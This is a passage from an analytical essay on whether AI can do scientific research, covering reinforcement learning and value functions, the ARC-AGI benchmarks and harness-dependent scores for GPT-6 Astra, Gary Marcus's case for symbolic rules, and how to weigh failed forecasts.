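The way RL works also limits where it can go next. As Sutskever explained to Patel, a model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. Training then grades the solution and applies the same grade to every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well things are going. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a standard way to learn one in the 1980s:

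new V(s) = V(s) + α × (r + V(s′) − V(s))

*V(s)* is the estimated value of the current situation, *s′* is the next situation, *r* is any reward received in between, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.6, loses a piece and now puts it at 0.2. The program can calculate the difference of −0.4 immediately, before the game ends. With α at 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.6 to 0.56.

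A value function for research would have to predict, after a week, that an experiment was unlikely to produce anything useful. Sutskever thinks that value functions speed up learning but don't make anything newly possible. In laboratory science, though, the speed of learning may determine whether current methods succeed. If 1,000 automated laboratories each produced one graded result a month, a model would get 12,000 grades a year, while a proof checker might supply as many in a day.

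Silver and Sutton's objection is largely out of date for mathematics and programming, where models already learn from the results of their own attempts. It is much stronger for sciences where experiments are slow. Even there, accepting it doesn't mean giving up human data, since a model trained on the literature wastes fewer experiments on what people already know.

### Handling new tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He argues that enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any task, so high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. Because research consists largely of unfamiliar tasks, such scores would not show that AI can do research. If he is right, models that excel at exams will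 do badly at simple tasks they have not been prepared for.

Chollet designed the first version of his test, ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The prediction held for years, as the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to about 5% in mid-2024. But in December 2024 a very expensive version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, and in July 2026 the foundation reported 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

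The second version, from 2025, used harder puzzles of the same type. Top scores had reached 40–50% by that December, according to a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Chollet criticized the companies' approach as "preemptive brute forcing", meaning that they tried to guess every possible task in advance and train on it.

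ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People with no preparation solved all of them, while the best model at launch scored 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

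score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%, so trying everything at random is nearly worthless. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model solved every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard, or that it solved fewer levels perfectly. The standard is also demanding. The Decoder describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

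In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. These are some of the scores on games that developers cannot see in advance:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. After each move, it keeps only the notes the model chose to write and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises long sessions instead of cutting off the beginning. The model is the same in both, but with the Standard harness it often had to work out the game again. This is also why its best run there cost $26,098, compared with $18,817 for the 99.9% result.

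TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large rise in a few months.

Which score is better depends on the purpose. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and it needs one set of rules to compare companies. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The Provider Adapter is therefore closer to how people take the test. It also contains no hints about particular games. This matters because Claude Opus 4.6, using an earlier harness built by hand for one game, scored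 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that current methods can't handle new tasks. Astra also needed few attempts, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

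But the games are new only in a limited sense, because they all have fixed rules, a definite goal and the same few kinds of action, and companies may have trained their models on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra also did not improve at everything. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on a broad index of other tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. According to TNW, Astra was worse than its predecessor at long-context reasoning and at scientific programming in Python, both of which matter more to a researcher than puzzle games do.

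### Explicit rules

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data. His argument, in outline, is:

1. Science depends on rules that hold in every case, such as those of arithmetic and logic.
2. A neural network learns patterns from examples, and the patterns can fail on cases unlike those examples.
3. Scaling makes such failures rarer but does not remove them.

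Therefore reliable AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks.

In a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he gave examples of models that drew five hands when asked for three or produced wiring diagrams that could kill somebody. He prefers systems with specialised parts, and his favourite is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. If he is right, models will keep making elementary mistakes in unusual cases, and systems that combine neural networks with rules will do better.

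Both predictions have held up fairly well. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test of knowledge, meaning how often it gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance, was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but the rate would still be very bad for a scientist. The most trustworthy AI results in mathematics come from language models working with a proof checker, which follows explicit rules.

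The reply is that such a combination already exists. A language model can be careless as long as an exact checker reviews its work. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed solutions are right, and a checker passes all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. About 28% of what it passes is then wrong. If only one proposal in 1,000 is right, that share rises to about 95%. A proof checker is valuable because its error rate is close to zero. Most sciences have only less reliable checks, such as a reviewer or a quick experiment, and their approval means less as problems get harder. Marcus's worry about reliability is therefore most serious in fields that have no exact rules to check against, and nobody knows how to write the rules he recommends for those fields.

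Marcus took Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games as support for his position. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. Astra did better by using symbols, which supports his view, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody built those symbols into the network. If the network developed them because training rewarded success, then symbols are useful and scaling can produce them, which weakens the claim that people must design them.

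Sutton once sent Marcus a message praising his long fight over "the limitations of LLMs", and Marcus presents this as a conversion. Both think language models are not enough, but Sutton wants systems that learn more for themselves, while Marcus wants people to build more into them.

### A scientist who forgets every month

A hypothetical system helps to show how much these missing abilities would matter. It matches a good scientist on any project lasting up to a month, then forgets everything, though its reports, data and programs remain. How much of science could it do?

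An AI system that could do any project of a month or less could do most data analyses, simulations, literature reviews and single experiments. It could also plan a research programme, which takes no more than a month. Slow experiments would not be a problem in themselves. One copy could start a two-year study of ageing in mice and another could analyse the results, because neither would have to work while the mice aged.

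Long projects need a handover each month. Suppose a month has 20 working days, and at each handover the system must spend a quarter of a day reading about each earlier month. Over two years, it would spend 69 of its 480 days reading, which leaves 86% of its time for work. By the 81st month, reading would take up all 20 days. A fixed-length summary would avoid this but lose something at each handover. If each handover preserved 90% of what remained of the judgement built up at the start, 9% would be left after 23 handovers.

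The ARC-AGI-3 tests are a small real version of this experiment. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised long sessions. Its score fell by almost two-thirds, to 13.3%, when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of long sessions. Astra at maximum effort lost only about a third, perhaps because it takes better notes. The games were not the same, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a more capable model can do more with written memory.

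The answer also depends on whether the system matches a newcomer or an experienced scientist. Patel guesses that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes productive after about six months. A system that only matched a good newcomer would always be at the level of a researcher in their first month, and might never be much use in a laboratory like that one. One that matched somebody with ten years in the same laboratory, by contrast, would already have most of what it needed.

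On the more generous reading, the system could probably do more than half of the working hours in mathematics, computer science and other fields where the important knowledge is written down. Its share would be smaller for work that people learn by apprenticeship, such as delicate surgery on animals. It would be worst at pursuing one difficult idea for 20 years and knowing from experience which approaches feel promising. Few research hours go into that kind of work, but they may matter far more than the rest. Thousands of copies working at once might partly compensate by trying approaches that one person would never have time for.

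### What failed predictions show

Some of these critics have made predictions that turned out wrong, and so have the optimists. Suppose a sceptic's theory gives an event a 10% chance and a rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the odds shift sixfold in favour of the rival theory. The evidence is that strong only if the sceptic's theory implied that 10% figure.

ARC Prize's mistaken guess about efficiency shows that one supposed difference between people and AI had disappeared in one kind of game. It doesn't show that the difference has disappeared in research, and it has no bearing on the objections about memory or physical skill. A single real obstacle would be enough to keep AI from doing some part of science, so refuting four objections doesn't refute the fifth. But each failed objection is a reason to put less trust in the next confident claim that some ability is out of reach.

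Sceptics can shield their theories from refutation by changing the test after seeing the results. A member of the forum mentioned above predicted that models would soon do well on ARC-AGI-3, that Chollet would say the companies had gamed it, and that he would release a fourth version. The charge is only partly fair. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* quotes Chollet as saying beforehand that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress. ARC Prize maintained that position when scores rose.

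Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be a disappointment, and many users were disappointed. But their reaction doesn't show that progress had stalled, since METR's time horizon had more than tripled in the six months up to GPT-5's release.

In 2025 two researchers at Anthropic told Patel that by the end of 2026 an AI agent would be able to do somebody's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts and requesting missing invoices. Patel put even odds on 2028. In September 2026, according to Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer but only 41.4% on one of automating whole workflows. If the researchers' forecast comes true a few months late, they will have overestimated the speed of progress but not mistaken its direction.

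A missed date is also weaker evidence against the optimists than it seems. If an optimist gave an event a 70% chance by some date and a rival thinks it will never happen, a miss multiplies the odds on the optimist's view by 0.3. Three separate misses would multiply them by 0.027, so a long series of misses is serious evidence even though a single one isn't. Marcus says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data will fix the problem next year. But those promises came from different people about different systems, and some of the promised abilities did arrive, though late.

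Forecasts that something won't happen by a given date are also hard to learn from. One sceptic wrote a post called *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. If there is none on that day, the result would still fit the view that AGI will arrive in 2032.
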